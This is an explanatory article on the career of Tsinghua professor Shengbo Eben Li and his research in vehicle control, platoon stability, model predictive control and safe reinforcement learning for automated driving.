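# Shengbo Eben Li: from vehicle control to safe reinforcement learning

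## Education, appointments and honours

Shengbo Eben Li (李升波) is a professor in the School of Vehicle and Mobility at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He trained in control engineering, the design of rules that turn a machine's measurements into actions. His early work was on cruise control, fuel-saving driving and lines of vehicles that follow one another automatically. Much of his recent work is on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. He is particularly interested in keeping such a program from doing anything dangerous while it earns that reward.

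A program that maximises its average reward may behave in ways that occasionally lead to disaster, as long as the average stays high. That might be tolerable in a game, but not on a road. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, which Li co-wrote, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving car that must not risk a collision to shorten its journey, and they require the safety condition to hold at every time step. Vehicle engineers have always worked under constraints of this kind, such as the limited strength of brakes, which is how someone from Li's background came to do research on safe AI.

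### Training and posts

Li took his first degree, in mechatronics and automation, at the University of Science and Technology Beijing between 2000 and 2004, according to Tsinghua University's *Shengbo Eben LI*, his English faculty profile. He then moved to Tsinghua's automotive department, where he completed a master's degree in 2006 and a doctorate in vehicle engineering in 2009. The profile gives 2004 as the starting year for both, so the master's years count towards the doctorate as well. Tsinghua gave his thesis its distinguished dissertation prize, as a biography in IEEE ITSS's *T-ITS Editorial Board Members* records. (The IEEE is the international professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, and the ITSS is its Intelligent Transportation Systems Society.)

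In 2007, midway through his doctorate, Li spent time in Stanford University's mechanical engineering department. The English profile calls this a "Joint Ph.D. Program", which is easy to misread as a Stanford degree. The Chinese version, Tsinghua University's *李升波*, uses 联合培养 ("joint training"), the usual term for a period at a second institution during a degree at the first. Some aggregator websites credit him with degrees from both Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, but Tsinghua's record lists neither degree. He went to Berkeley in 2015 as a visiting scholar, when he was already an associate professor.

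After his doctorate, Li held a postdoctoral post at the University of Michigan from 2009 to 2011. He returned to Tsinghua in 2012 as an assistant research fellow, then became an associate professor in 2014 and a full professor in 2020. According to the Chinese profile, the full professorship is tenured, and he already had tenure for part of his time as associate professor.

The short biography in Li's papers gets this order slightly wrong. According to the version in *FAST* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on speeding up the training of driving software in simulation, he worked at Stanford, Michigan and Berkeley "before joining Tsinghua University". That cannot be right for Berkeley, and in 2007 he was a Tsinghua doctoral student. The dated list is more reliable. Neither the Tsinghua profiles nor the IEEE biography names his doctoral supervisor or the professors who hosted him abroad.

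### Where he works now

Li is a professor in the School of Vehicle and Mobility, the successor to the automotive department. Tsinghua University (2025) counted 86 faculty and staff at the school in December 2025, including 30 professors and five members of China's national academies. Within the school, Li belongs to the group listed in Tsinghua University's *Institute of Intelligent Mobility*.

He also belongs to the State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Green Vehicle and Mobility, which the Chinese government designates for research of national importance. Its staff page, Tsinghua University's *李升波* (2025), lists him in a team working on a "safe driving brain" for connected vehicles. The laboratory's director is Keqiang Li, a senior figure in Chinese intelligent-vehicle research, who chaired the automotive department from 2007 to 2016, according to Tsinghua University's *Li Keqiang*.

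Li's research group is the Intelligent Driving Lab (iDLab). The biography reproduced on DeepAI's aggregator page *Shengbo Eben Li* lists him as its leader, and Tsinghua's Chinese profile of him gives the iDLab website as his group's.

Li's newest affiliation is with Tsinghua's College of AI, which the university founded in 2024. The clearest evidence of when the affiliation began is in two versions of a tutorial by Yang, Zheng and colleagues, *The Feasibility of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. The earlier version lists Li only under the vehicle school and the state key laboratory, while a revision dated 30 January 2026 adds the College of AI. The two papers of May and June 2026 already mentioned list him under the vehicle school and the college. A Tsinghua news item of 11 September 2026, announcing the group's theory of safety guarantees for reinforcement learning, also placed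 "Prof. Shengbo Eben Li's Group" in the School of Vehicle and Mobility and the School of Artificial Intelligence (another English name for the college).

So the affiliation dates from January 2026 at the latest, but its terms are less clear. The college's website, run by Tsinghua University, separates full-time from adjunct principal investigators. An adjunct post would fit a professor whose main appointment is elsewhere, but that is a guess. In June 2026, his faculty profile still gave the vehicle school as his only current post.

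### Honours

Li's honours include prizes for finished work, as well as grants and talent schemes that support future research. The table lists the main ones.

| Year | Honour | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | National Award for Technological Invention, second class | A new technology with proven practical use; a state prize |
| 2016 | Changjiang Scholars Program, young professorship | Promising younger professors; a Ministry of Education scheme |
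| 2016 | Excellent Young Scholar, National Natural Science Foundation of China | Early-career researchers, through a competitive grant |
| 2018 | National Science and Technology Progress Award, second class | Technology carried into industry or public use; a state prize |
| 2020 | Grand Prize, China automotive industry science and technology award | Technical advances in the car industry |
| 2021 | Natural Science Award, Chinese Association of Automation, first class | Basic research in control and automation; a learned society's prize |
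| 2022 | Youth Science and Technology Award, Ministry of Education | Young researchers; ten recipients a year, by Li's own biography |
| 2024 | China New Development Award, Springer Nature | Work by Chinese authors; a publisher's award |

The two national prizes are the most important, and both normally go to teams. Tsinghua's profiles of Li give the year and class of each but not the project or the other winners. Keqiang Li's record provides a strong hint about these missing details. Tsinghua's experts page (*专家团队*) credits him with two second-class national invention awards, one second-class national progress award and one automotive industry grand prize. Shengbo Li's invention, progress and automotive prizes are of the same types and classes. The page also describes the work Keqiang Li is known for, three generations of driving systems that all went into industrial use. The first was for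 safety, the second integrated several functions, and the third used data from connected vehicles.

It would not be surprising if the two men shared some or all of these prizes for that work, but the page gives no years or project titles to confirm it. The national prizes of 2013 and 2018 are more clearly awards for usable technology, and they are not evidence about the quality of Li's theoretical work on learning. The automation society's 2021 award is more likely to be relevant to that work, though Tsinghua does not give its subject either. Springer published Li's textbook on reinforcement learning in 2023 and he received the Springer Nature award in 2024, but the profile does not connect the two.

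The English and Chinese lists sometimes describe the same honour quite differently. For 2018, the English page lists a "Distinguished Career Award" from Beijing's science and technology commission, while the Chinese page lists a grant to lead a project in the first round of the Beijing Natural Science Foundation's scheme for distinguished young researchers. Li also received two teaching prizes from Tsinghua, one for mentoring in 2020 and one for young faculty in 2021.

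### Editorial work and publications

Much of Li's professional service has been in the IEEE's Intelligent Transportation Systems Society. He has been an associate editor of its *Transactions* and its magazine since 2017, and a senior editor of its open-access journal since 2022. Tsinghua lists his term on the society's Board of Governors as 2018 to 2020, but the biography in the *FAST* paper still describes him as a member six years after that end date. In 2018 he also chaired the organising committee of AVEC, a conference on advanced vehicle control, in Beijing.

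In 2023 he joined the editors of a journal outside transport, the IEEE's *Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. His description of his own field has changed in a similar way. His IEEE biography, from about 2017, lists his interests as powertrain energy management, batteries, driver behaviour, connected vehicles and platoon control, and does not mention reinforcement learning. His current Tsinghua profile includes reinforcement learning among five headings, alongside robotics, and he teaches a graduate course on it.

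Counts of Li's papers and patents depend on when they were made. His IEEE biography listed about 110 papers and more than 20 patents. The June 2026 copy of his Tsinghua University profile listed more than 230 papers, over 25,000 citations on Google Scholar and an h-index of 78, meaning that 78 of his papers had at least 78 citations each. The latest papers on that list are from 2025, so the totals may be somewhat older than the page. The *FAST* biography, also from June 2026, gave only "over 190" papers, presumably because nobody had updated it.

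### Basic terms

Nearly all of Li's work uses five ideas, which can be explained with the example of one car following another. Suppose the follower travels at 25 metres per second, the leader at 20, and the gap between them is 40 metres. These three numbers make up the **state**. If neither car changes speed, the gap shrinks by 5 metres every second and closes after eight seconds. The follower's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes, is the **action**.

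**Optimal control** means choosing the actions over time so that a stated cost is as low as possible. A simple cost for the follower is

$$\sum_t \left[(d_t - d^*)^2 + w\,a_t^2\right],$$

where $d_t$ is the gap at step $t$, $d^*$ is the gap the designer wants, $a_t$ is the acceleration and $w$ is a weight. With a large $w$ the car drives gently and lets the gap wander. With a small $w$ it holds the gap closely, at the price of more braking and accelerating. The designer can add a constraint, for instance that the gap must always stay above zero, and then no saving in cost can justify a collision.

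**Model predictive control** (MPC) repeatedly solves a short version of this problem as the car drives. The controller predicts perhaps the next five steps, finds the best five accelerations, applies the first one, measures the new state and starts over. Each measurement lets it correct for the leader's unexpected moves. Its weakness is that it looks only a short way ahead. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the later version of the tutorial mentioned above, simulate emergency braking with a five-step horizon and no extra condition on where each plan must end. The plans made at the second and third steps look acceptable because they end before the constraint would be broken. By the fourth step the controller is braking as hard as it can but can no longer avoid breaking the constraint.

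A **policy** is a rule that gives an action for every state. For a gap of 40 metres closing at 5 metres per second, it might return moderate braking. In Li's recent work the policy is usually a neural network. MPC also gives an action for each state, but it does so by solving an optimisation problem, while a trained network only evaluates a formula.

**Reinforcement learning** (RL) finds a policy by trial. The program drives the follower, normally in simulation, collects a reward at each step and adjusts the network so as to collect more. The cost above with its sign reversed would serve as a reward. Zhang and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

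$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(x_t,\pi(x_t))\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $x_t$ the state and $r$ the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, typically just below 1, gives later rewards less weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the situations in which the car might start. Most of the computing is done before the car goes on the road. But training usually starts from random settings, so an early policy may well drive into the vehicle ahead, and Yang and colleagues stress that a half-trained policy may not satisfy the problem's constraints.

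A **value function** gives the same kind of sum for a single starting state, namely the total reward or cost expected from there under a given policy. The 40-metre gap has one value if the policy brakes early and another if it brakes late. A value function can also measure danger. Zhang and colleagues assign 1 to every step that breaks the constraint and 0 to every other step, then add up the discounted numbers. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a single violation ten steps ahead gives a value of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. The value is zero only if the policy never breaks the constraint from that state onward.

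## Cruise control, fuel-saving driving and vehicle platoons

Li's early research dealt with this situation, in which one vehicle follows another. Ordinary cruise control holds a set speed. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) also measures the gap to the vehicle ahead, usually by radar, and slows the car when the gap gets too short. As in the cost function above, the controller has to balance keeping a steady gap against driving gently, which also saves fuel. If the gap grows too large, cars from the next lane can cut in.

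### Several aims in one controller

Li, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Model Predictive Multi-Objective Vehicular Adaptive Cruise Control*, used MPC to handle these aims together. The second Li is Keqiang Li, and the other authors were Rajesh Rajamani, a vehicle-control specialist at the University of Minnesota, and Jianqiang Wang of Tsinghua. Their controller has two layers. The upper layer chooses an acceleration, and the lower layer makes the vehicle deliver it. In outline, the upper layer minimises

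$$\sum_t \left(w_e\,e_t^2 + w_f\,f_t^2 + w_h\,h_t^2\right),$$

where $e_t$ is the error in following the leader, $f_t$ stands for fuel use and $h_t$ is the difference from how a typical driver would respond. The $w$'s are weights, as before.

Li and his co-authors made ride comfort a constraint rather than a term in this sum. The other constraints were the range of gaps that drivers will tolerate and the distance needed to avoid a rear-end crash. If another car cuts in sharply, there may be no sequence of accelerations that meets every limit, which leaves the optimiser without a solution. They therefore used "constraint softening", which lets a plan exceed a limit but penalises it heavily for doing so. In his later work on feasible regions, Li instead sought to determine in advance which states allow a limit to be kept.

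In detailed simulations of a heavy truck, Li and colleagues found that fuel economy and tracking improved, while following behaviour still suited the driver. They had also used simulation to test an earlier version, *Multi-objective coordinated control for advanced adaptive cruise control system* (2009), which they presented in Shanghai the year Li finished his doctorate.

Putting MPC in a real car is harder because the car's computer has to finish each optimisation before the next step is due. In *Fast Online Computation of a Model Predictive Controller*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2015) made the problem smaller by holding the planned acceleration constant over blocks of several steps, so that a 20-step plan might have five unknowns instead of 20. They also relaxed some of the constraints at future steps. To keep the controller stable, they required every plan to end with zero error, a type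 of condition missing from the emergency-braking example above. They tested this fuel-saving cruise controller in real-time simulation and in the field, so it has better practical support than most of Li's work from these years. It ran much faster with little loss of performance, but relaxing constraints inside the plan makes the safety check less thorough.

For hilly roads, *Instantaneous feedback control for a fuel prioritized vehicle cruising system on highways* gives formulas that need only the current slope, not the slope of the road ahead, and take less than a millisecond per step on average. It adds a separate car-following rule to prevent rear-end collisions.

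### Pulse and glide

During his postdoctoral years at Michigan, Li worked with Huei Peng, a professor there, to find out when "pulse and glide" driving uses less fuel than driving at a steady speed. Competitors in fuel-economy contests use this technique, in which they accelerate hard briefly, coast, and repeat. The usual advice for saving fuel is to accelerate gently and keep a steady speed.

The reason it can work is that a petrol engine is inefficient at low power, and a car cruising on a level road needs little power. The 2.0-litre engine modelled by Li and Peng (2011), in *Strategies to Minimize Fuel Consumption of Passenger Cars during Car-Following Scenarios*, is most efficient at roughly 45 kilowatts. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a car needs 9 kilowatts to hold its speed and burns 0.9 grams of fuel per second at that power. At 45 kilowatts it burns 2.7 grams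 per second, and when idling 0.15. Running at 45 kilowatts for a fifth of the time also gives an average of 9 kilowatts, but the average fuel rate is

$$0.2 \times 2.7 + 0.8 \times 0.15 = 0.66 \text{ grams per second},$$

about 27% less. The car stores the extra energy as speed during the pulse and spends it during the glide.

Li and Peng explain the general case with a graph of fuel rate against power. If an engine switches between idling and its most efficient point, its average lies on the straight line between them. At lower powers this line is below the engine's curve, so pulsing uses less fuel than running steadily. At higher powers the curve bends upwards, and any switching uses more. Air drag rises with the square of speed, which also makes a steady speed more economical, and if the engine were equally efficient at every power, a steady speed would use less fuel than pulsing. The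 argument for pulsing therefore does not automatically apply to electric cars.

To find the best driving pattern, Li and Peng solved an optimal control problem covering 100 seconds of driving. The leader held a constant speed between 5 and 45 metres per second, and the follower had to stay within 3 metres of its desired gap. The follower also had to finish at the leader's speed and with its initial gap, so that it could not appear to save fuel by slowing down. They added a penalty for rapid changes in engine torque, which waste some fuel.

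Full pulse and glide was best at medium speeds, with a maximum saving of about 32% over steady driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). At very low speeds a gentler version was technically optimal, but it saved so little that Li and Peng recommended a constant speed below 5 metres per second. They also recommended a constant speed above 35 metres per second. These results assume an idealised car whose transmission always picks the best gear ratio and whose engine responds instantly. Li and Peng also cite an earlier test of a real 2007 Ford Focus, in which pulse and glide cut fuel use by 33% to 77%, but with the engine off during the glide.

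The next controller could cope with delays in the engine and transmission, speed changes by the car ahead, and errors in the model of the car. Keqiang Li and Jianqiang Wang joined this work. The controller switches between pulsing and gliding as the gap to the car ahead changes. In *Minimum Fuel Control Strategy in Automated Car-Following Scenarios*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2012) reported fuel economy up to 20% better than with a standard controller that penalises squared errors. They simulated uniform traffic and traffic with natural speed variations, but did not report a road test.

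A car that keeps speeding up and slowing down may disturb everyone behind it. Li and colleagues respond that their controller contains this effect by keeping the gap within precise bounds. Those bounds limit how far the automated car strays, but they don't determine how the next driver reacts. If ten similar cars behind it each burn 2% more fuel, they cancel out a 20% saving in the automated car.

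*Effect of Pulse-and-Glide Strategy on Traffic Flow for a Platoon* (2015) therefore examined the smoothness and fuel economy of mixed traffic. It simulated three scenarios on a flat, single-lane highway, with automated cars that pulse and glide among cars that follow a standard model of average human driving. This is the right comparison, though the model leaves out the drivers in real traffic who brake late or follow too closely. The fuel argument for a single pulse-and-glide car is strong, but the case for filling a road with such cars depends on whether the drivers behind each one damp or amplify its changes in speed.

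### What a platoon consists of

The same question arises in a platoon, where every vehicle is automated and the gaps may be short. Platoons could increase road capacity and reduce fuel use. Engineers have studied them since the 1960s, and projects in Europe and Japan had demonstrated them in the real world before Li and his colleagues published their main theoretical results.

Much of this theory came from Li's collaboration with Yang Zheng, then also at Tsinghua. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Stability Margin Improvement of Vehicular Platoon Considering Undirected Topology and Asymmetric Control*, describe a platoon by four components:

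- the vehicle dynamics, meaning how each car responds to a command;
- the information flow topology;
- the controller in each car, which uses only the data that reaches it;
- the formation geometry, or spacing rule.

This description lets an engineer change one component and work out the effect on the whole platoon. For example, a constant-distance spacing rule might set a gap of 10 metres at any speed, while a constant-time rule of 1.5 seconds sets a gap of 37.5 metres at 25 metres per second. Zheng and Li adopted the constant-distance rule because it fits more cars on the road, although it also makes the platoon harder to control.

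A platoon can be stable in two senses. It is internally stable, the ordinary sense, if every car eventually returns to its proper place after a disturbance. It is string stable if the disturbance doesn't grow as it passes down the line. Suppose the first follower's gap is wrong by 1 metre and the error grows by 10% at each car. By the twentieth follower, it is about 6 metres. The platoon is still internally stable if the error later dies away at every car, but with short gaps some cars could already have crashed.

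### Why long platoons can be sluggish

Zheng, Li and colleagues, in *Stability and Scalability of Homogeneous Vehicular Platoon*, a companion paper printed in 2016, studied internal stability in platoons of identical cars. Jianqiang Wang, Dongpu Cao and Keqiang Li were the other authors. Each car compares itself with every vehicle $j$ whose data it receives and commands the acceleration

$$u_i = -\sum_j \left[k_1(s_i-s_j-d_{i,j}) + k_2(v_i-v_j) + k_3(a_i-a_j)\right],$$

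where $s$, $v$ and $a$ are position, speed and acceleration, $d_{i,j}$ is the desired spacing and the $k$'s are fixed gains. The car's actual acceleration lags behind the command, with a time constant $\tau$.

The topology enters through a matrix with one row for each follower. The diagonal entry counts the vehicles from which that follower receives data, including the leader, and a −1 marks each fellow follower among them. With three followers, the matrices for cars that receive data only from the car ahead, and for cars that also receive data from the car behind, are

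$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\-1&1&0\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix determine how fast errors die out. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ belongs to a particular pattern of errors along the line, and that pattern behaves like a single car whose gains have all been multiplied by $\lambda$. Its motion depends on the roots of

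$$\tau z^3 + (1+\lambda k_3)z^2 + \lambda k_2 z + \lambda k_1 = 0.$$

All the roots must have negative real parts, and the stability margin is the distance from zero to the real part closest to it. A small eigenvalue therefore acts like a weak controller. The table gives the smallest eigenvalue for the six topologies that Zheng and Li consider.

| Each follower receives data from | 5 followers | 10 followers |
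|---|---|---|
| The car ahead | 1 | 1 |
| The car ahead and the leader | 1 | 1 |
| The two cars ahead | 1 | 1 |
| The two cars ahead and the leader | 1 | 1 |
| The cars ahead and behind | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| The cars ahead and behind, and the leader | 1 | 1 |

Only one topology gets worse as the platoon gets longer, the one in which followers also use data from the car behind. Its smallest eigenvalue is $2-2\cos(\pi/(2N+1))$ for $N$ followers, which is close to $\pi^2/4N^2$ for a long line. The extra data hurts because when every gap is slightly too long, a car in the middle is too far from both the car ahead and the car behind, so its two corrections nearly cancel. Only the first follower is tied directly to the leader, and its correction has to pass back through all the others.

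With $k_1=1$, $k_2=2$, $k_3=1$ and a lag of half a second, the slowest oscillation takes about 1.2 seconds to halve when the smallest eigenvalue is 1. For cars that receive data from ahead and behind, it takes about 12 seconds with five followers and 42 seconds with ten. When $\lambda$ is small, the margin is roughly $\lambda(k_2-\tau k_1)/2$, so it shrinks in proportion to $1/N^2$, the rate that Zheng and colleagues prove. With suitable gains, the platoon remains stable at any finite length, but a long one recovers so slowly that new disturbances will arrive before the old ones have gone.

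One remedy is to send the leader's data to many cars. If all the links between followers run both ways, the smallest eigenvalue can't exceed the fraction of followers that receive data from the leader. If five of 100 followers receive it, the eigenvalue is at most 0.05. This is why Zheng and colleagues find that the margin vanishes in long platoons unless many followers have a link to the leader.

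Their other remedy, asymmetric control, requires no new radio links. Each car responds more strongly to the car ahead than to the car behind. If the weights are $1+\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, the smallest eigenvalue stays above $2-2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$ for a platoon of any length. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, this bound is about 0.27, twelve times the smallest eigenvalue for ten followers under equal weights.

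Hao, Barooah and Mehta had already shown, in *Stability Margin Scaling Laws for Distributed Formation Control* (2010), how the margin depends on the network and that a small asymmetry improves it. But much of the earlier work treated each car as a point that accelerates instantly on command, and some of the proofs held only for very slight asymmetry. Zheng and Li included the powertrain's lag and allowed larger asymmetries. They proved their results and illustrated them with simulated passenger cars. In the asymmetric-control paper, they assumed that radio links never delay or lose data.

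### The remaining problem of string stability

The topology in which each car uses information only from the car ahead has the best-known string stability problem, even though its eigenvalue of 1 at any platoon length makes it look ideal in the table. Zheng and colleagues recount earlier proofs that, with identical linear controllers and a constant-distance rule, small spacing errors can grow from car to car. The eigenvalue describes how quickly errors eventually die out, not how large they may become first. Asymmetric control has the same problem when $\varepsilon$ reaches 1, because each car then does not respond to the one behind and the platoon returns to this topology.

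One way around this problem is for the leader to broadcast its data to every car, though this brings communication delays. Another is for the cars to keep a constant time gap, which takes up more road. Using different controllers in different cars also helps, but their gains must then increase with the length of the platoon. Zheng and Li's theorems about the margin do not show which of these is best, and a designer would need to check string stability separately.

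A related paper, *Platooning of Connected Vehicles with Undirected Topologies* (2016), covers robustness to outside disturbances and presents controllers that limit their effect. *Cooperative Control of Heterogeneous Connected Vehicles with Directed Acyclic Interactions* (2018) applies the four-part description to platoons of differing vehicles whose data links form no loops.

### Letting each car plan for itself

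Linear controllers cannot directly enforce limits such as maximum braking. MPC can, but a single computer planning for the whole platoon would need data from every car. In *Distributed Model Predictive Control for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons under Unidirectional Topologies* (2016), Zheng, Li and colleagues instead let each vehicle solve its own small optimisation problem, using data only from its neighbours. Their co-authors were Keqiang Li and two Berkeley professors: Francesco Borrelli, an MPC specialist, and J. Karl Hedrick, a pioneer of platoon control. Shengbo Li had been a visiting scholar at Berkeley the year before.

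Separate planning is difficult because each car has to predict what the others will do. In this method, neighbouring cars exchange assumed trajectories, and a penalty discourages each car from departing from the one it shared. The car can still change its plan, but not so abruptly that its neighbours' plans become useless. Each car's plan must also end in a state that matches the average of its neighbours' states, adjusted for spacing, so the cars converge on a common speed even if some do not know the leader's speed in advance.

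The stability proof adds up the cost functions of all the cars and shows that the total keeps falling if the weights satisfy an explicit condition. A platoon that fails this condition may still be stable. The tests were again simulations of passenger cars.

Later researchers have begun to test distributed MPC on physical vehicles. In *Distributed Model Predictive Control for Heterogeneous Platoons with Affine Spacing Policies*, Shaham and Padır (2024) developed a version that also allows gaps to grow with speed. It works with any topology in which each vehicle can communicate with one ahead of it. They simulated 50 vehicles and ran four physical ones, each a tenth of full size.

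## The move to reinforcement learning for driving

The optimisation problem that MPC solves at every time step gets harder with each road user the car has to avoid. Li's group had turned to reinforcement learning by the end of 2019, and several of its early papers give this computational burden as a reason. *Centralized Cooperation for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2019) cites another team's MPC scheme that took about 1.76 seconds per decision, while the cars in its own simulations needed a decision every tenth of a second. A trained policy can meet that deadline because most of the computing happens during training.

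In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Decision-Making without Reliance on Labeled Driving Data*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2020) gave a different reason for using reinforcement learning. Engineers who write driving rules by hand have to foresee every situation the car might meet. A program that imitates people needs a huge amount of labelled driving data, and the examples conflict because people often react differently to the same situation. A program that learns by trial and error in a simulator doesn't need handwritten rules or labelled data.

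The argument about computing time is sound, but the group's figures probably overstate the advantage. *Continuous-time finite-horizon ADP for automated vehicle controller design with high efficiency* (2020) reports a learned controller that computes each step 500 times faster than nonlinear MPC, but that MPC used Ipopt, a general-purpose solver. *AutoMPC* (2025) describes more specialised tools, such as FORCES PRO, which generates solver code for one control problem. Li had field-tested a fast MPC cruise controller by 2015, though it only had to choose an acceleration behind one other car. His group also kept working on MPC, and his publication list at Tsinghua University includes a 2024 paper on learning the cost function that MPC should minimise.

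### Two ways through an intersection

Li has worked on junctions without traffic lights using both approaches. In *Distributed Conflict-free Cooperation for Multiple Connected Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) used distributed control and arranged the approaching cars in a "virtual platoon", which treats cars on different roads as if they shared a lane.

*A Graph-based Conflict-free Cooperation Method for Intelligent Electric Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2021) explains how such a platoon works. The method first finds which cars' paths conflict, then arranges the cars in a tree so that those on the same level never conflict. Each car needs only a simple feedback rule to follow the one above it in the tree, matching its speed and staying a set distance further from the junction. For example, two cars going straight on from the north and south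 can cross at the same time, so they share a level. A car from the east would cut across both, so it goes on the next level and arrives perhaps 15 metres behind.

Guan and colleagues instead trained one central policy to control eight cars at once, two from each direction, at up to 10 metres per second. The network receives each car's speed and its distance from the middle of the junction, and returns an acceleration for each car. The cars keep to set paths, so the policy doesn't steer. It loses 1 point for every time step and 50 for a collision. It gains 10 points when a car gets through and 50 when all eight have.

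For training, they adapted proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Their version also learned from imagined driving generated with a simple model of the cars' motion. It needed about 500 rounds of training, half as many as ordinary PPO.

In simulation, the learned policy got all eight cars through in 53 steps on average, compared with 241 for the MPC scheme. The policy took about 0.004 seconds per decision, while MPC averaged 1.65 seconds and sometimes took up to 30. The MPC scheme tended to stop cars whose paths conflicted, whereas the learned policy only slowed them down.

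Guan and colleagues did not test the virtual platoon, so their results don't show that learning beats it. Saving computation is also a weaker argument for learning here, since simple feedback rules already need little computation. The learned policy works out its own crossing order and speeds, but it handles a fixed set of eight cars, needs data from all of them and only discourages collisions. The penalty for a crash equals that for 50 time steps, or five seconds of delay, and the policy also loses any rewards it would still have earned.

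Research on distributed control remains active. Li co-wrote *Cooperation of Multiple Connected Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* with Bian and others, and *Distributed Platoon Control for Safe and Smooth Crossing at an Unsignalized Intersection* (2026) returns to platoon control to address the same problem.

### Learning separate manoeuvres

Duan and colleagues' hierarchical method controls a single car on a simulated two-lane motorway. The car has to reach a point 500 to 1,000 metres ahead, in either lane, as fast as possible without hitting anyone or breaking traffic rules. They divided the task into three manoeuvres, which are staying in lane, changing left and changing right. Each manoeuvre has one network for steering and another for acceleration, both trained only on rewards for that manoeuvre. A master policy then learns which manoeuvre to use at each moment. The networks output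 small changes to the steering angle and acceleration, so neither can change abruptly.

Dividing the task makes each reward easier to write, but people still have to write it. Duan and colleagues also chose the manoeuvres and the 26 quantities that describe the car, the road, the traffic and the destination. In *Integrated Decision and Control* (2021), Guan, Ren and colleagues, including Duan and Li, later criticised the method for its complicated reward functions.

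### Integrated decision and control

Their alternative uses the same kind of cost for every manoeuvre. It charges the car for straying from a given path and speed, plus a small amount for steering and accelerating. At a junction, the system works as follows:

1. It takes several smooth candidate paths from the map, ignoring other traffic, and gives each a target speed.
2. For each path, a value network estimates the cost of following it for the next 2.5 seconds, given the positions and speeds of nearby cars.
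3. The system picks the path with the lowest cost, and a policy network returns the steering angle and acceleration for following it.
4. A "safety shield" checks the next five steps, or half a second. If it predicts a collision, it substitutes the nearest action that avoids one.

This is an actor-critic design, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good they are. Here the critic also chooses the path. Both networks learn offline, before the car drives. The actor's training minimises

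$$J_p = J_{\text{actor}} + \rho\,J_{\text{penalty}},$$

where $J_{\text{actor}}$ is the expected tracking cost and $J_{\text{penalty}}$ measures how badly the predicted motion breaks the constraints. The constraints cover distances to other cars and road edges, and stopping at red lights. The algorithm improves the policy for a while, raises the penalty factor $\rho$, and repeats.

Guan and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraints, but in the proof $\rho$ grows without limit. In their training, $\rho$ rose by 10% every 10,000 iterations for 200,000 iterations and ended at less than seven times its starting value. They acknowledge that the policy has no strict safety guarantee because training covers only a sample of states and the networks are imperfect, and they added the shield for this reason.

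The shield looks only half a second ahead, however. A car at 10 metres per second covers five metres in that time, but needs ten metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The shield may therefore detect a collision only when braking can no longer prevent it, as in the earlier emergency-braking example.

Guan and colleagues first compared their system in simulation with MPC, which again used Ipopt. The two chose the same path and similar actions, but MPC took about 1,000 milliseconds per step and the trained networks took less than 10. The team then compared the system with two other methods in 100 simulations. One was a rule-based planner adapted from earlier work by Li with Jianyu Chen, Masayoshi Tomizuka of Berkeley and others. The other was an RL policy that learned only from a reward for crossing safely and a penalty for crashing.

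| | Integrated decision and control | Rule-based planner | Reward-only RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Red lights run | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Decisions that took over a second | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Average time to cross (seconds) | 7.9 | 24.4 | 6.7 |
| Discomfort from acceleration | 1.84 | 1.41 | 3.21 |

The new system was much safer than reward-only RL and much quicker than the planner, though the planner gave a smoother ride. But 100 runs without a collision are too few to establish safety on a road. A system that crashed in 3% of crossings would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

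They also drove a real car through a real intersection, but for legal reasons the other traffic and the signals existed only in simulation. The simulator received the car's measured position and speed and returned the surrounding traffic. In nine runs, three each for turning left, turning right and going straight, an onboard computer with a laptop processor chose every action within 15 milliseconds. When someone abruptly turned the steering wheel during a left turn, the system corrected the car's course. These tests show that the networks can control a physical car in real time, but not whether the car can detect other road users with its own sensors.

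The group developed the framework further in *Self-learned Intelligence for Integrated Decision and Control of Automated Vehicles* (2021), with Yangang Ren as first author.

### Correcting inflated values

An actor can only be as good as its critic's estimates, which tend to be too high. In many RL algorithms, the critic learns a Q-value, the total future reward expected from taking a particular action and then following the policy. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, but the critic estimates each at either 9 or 11, with equal chances. The higher of the two estimates will be 11 three times out of four, so an algorithm that always takes the higher one will use an average value of 10.5. The critic then uses this inflated value to estimate the values of earlier states, so the error spreads.

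Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, tackled the problem by having the critic learn a distribution of returns. It estimates the average return $Q$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, which shows how widely returns vary. In simplified form, its update is

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \beta\,\frac{y-Q}{\sigma^2},$$

where $y$ is the new target and $\beta$ the learning rate. If $\sigma$ is 2, the critic moves only a quarter as far as it would if $\sigma$ were 1, and an inflated target does a quarter of the damage. The authors show that $\sigma$ tends to grow where returns are random or estimates are poor, which is where caution helps most. But this analysis concerns a single update, and smaller steps also slow down correct learning, so the method still needed support from experiments.

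They tested it on five simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid figure run, it scored 20% higher than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the leading algorithm they had built on. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, while the new method needed only one critic. Toyota helped fund both this work and the research on integrated decision and control.

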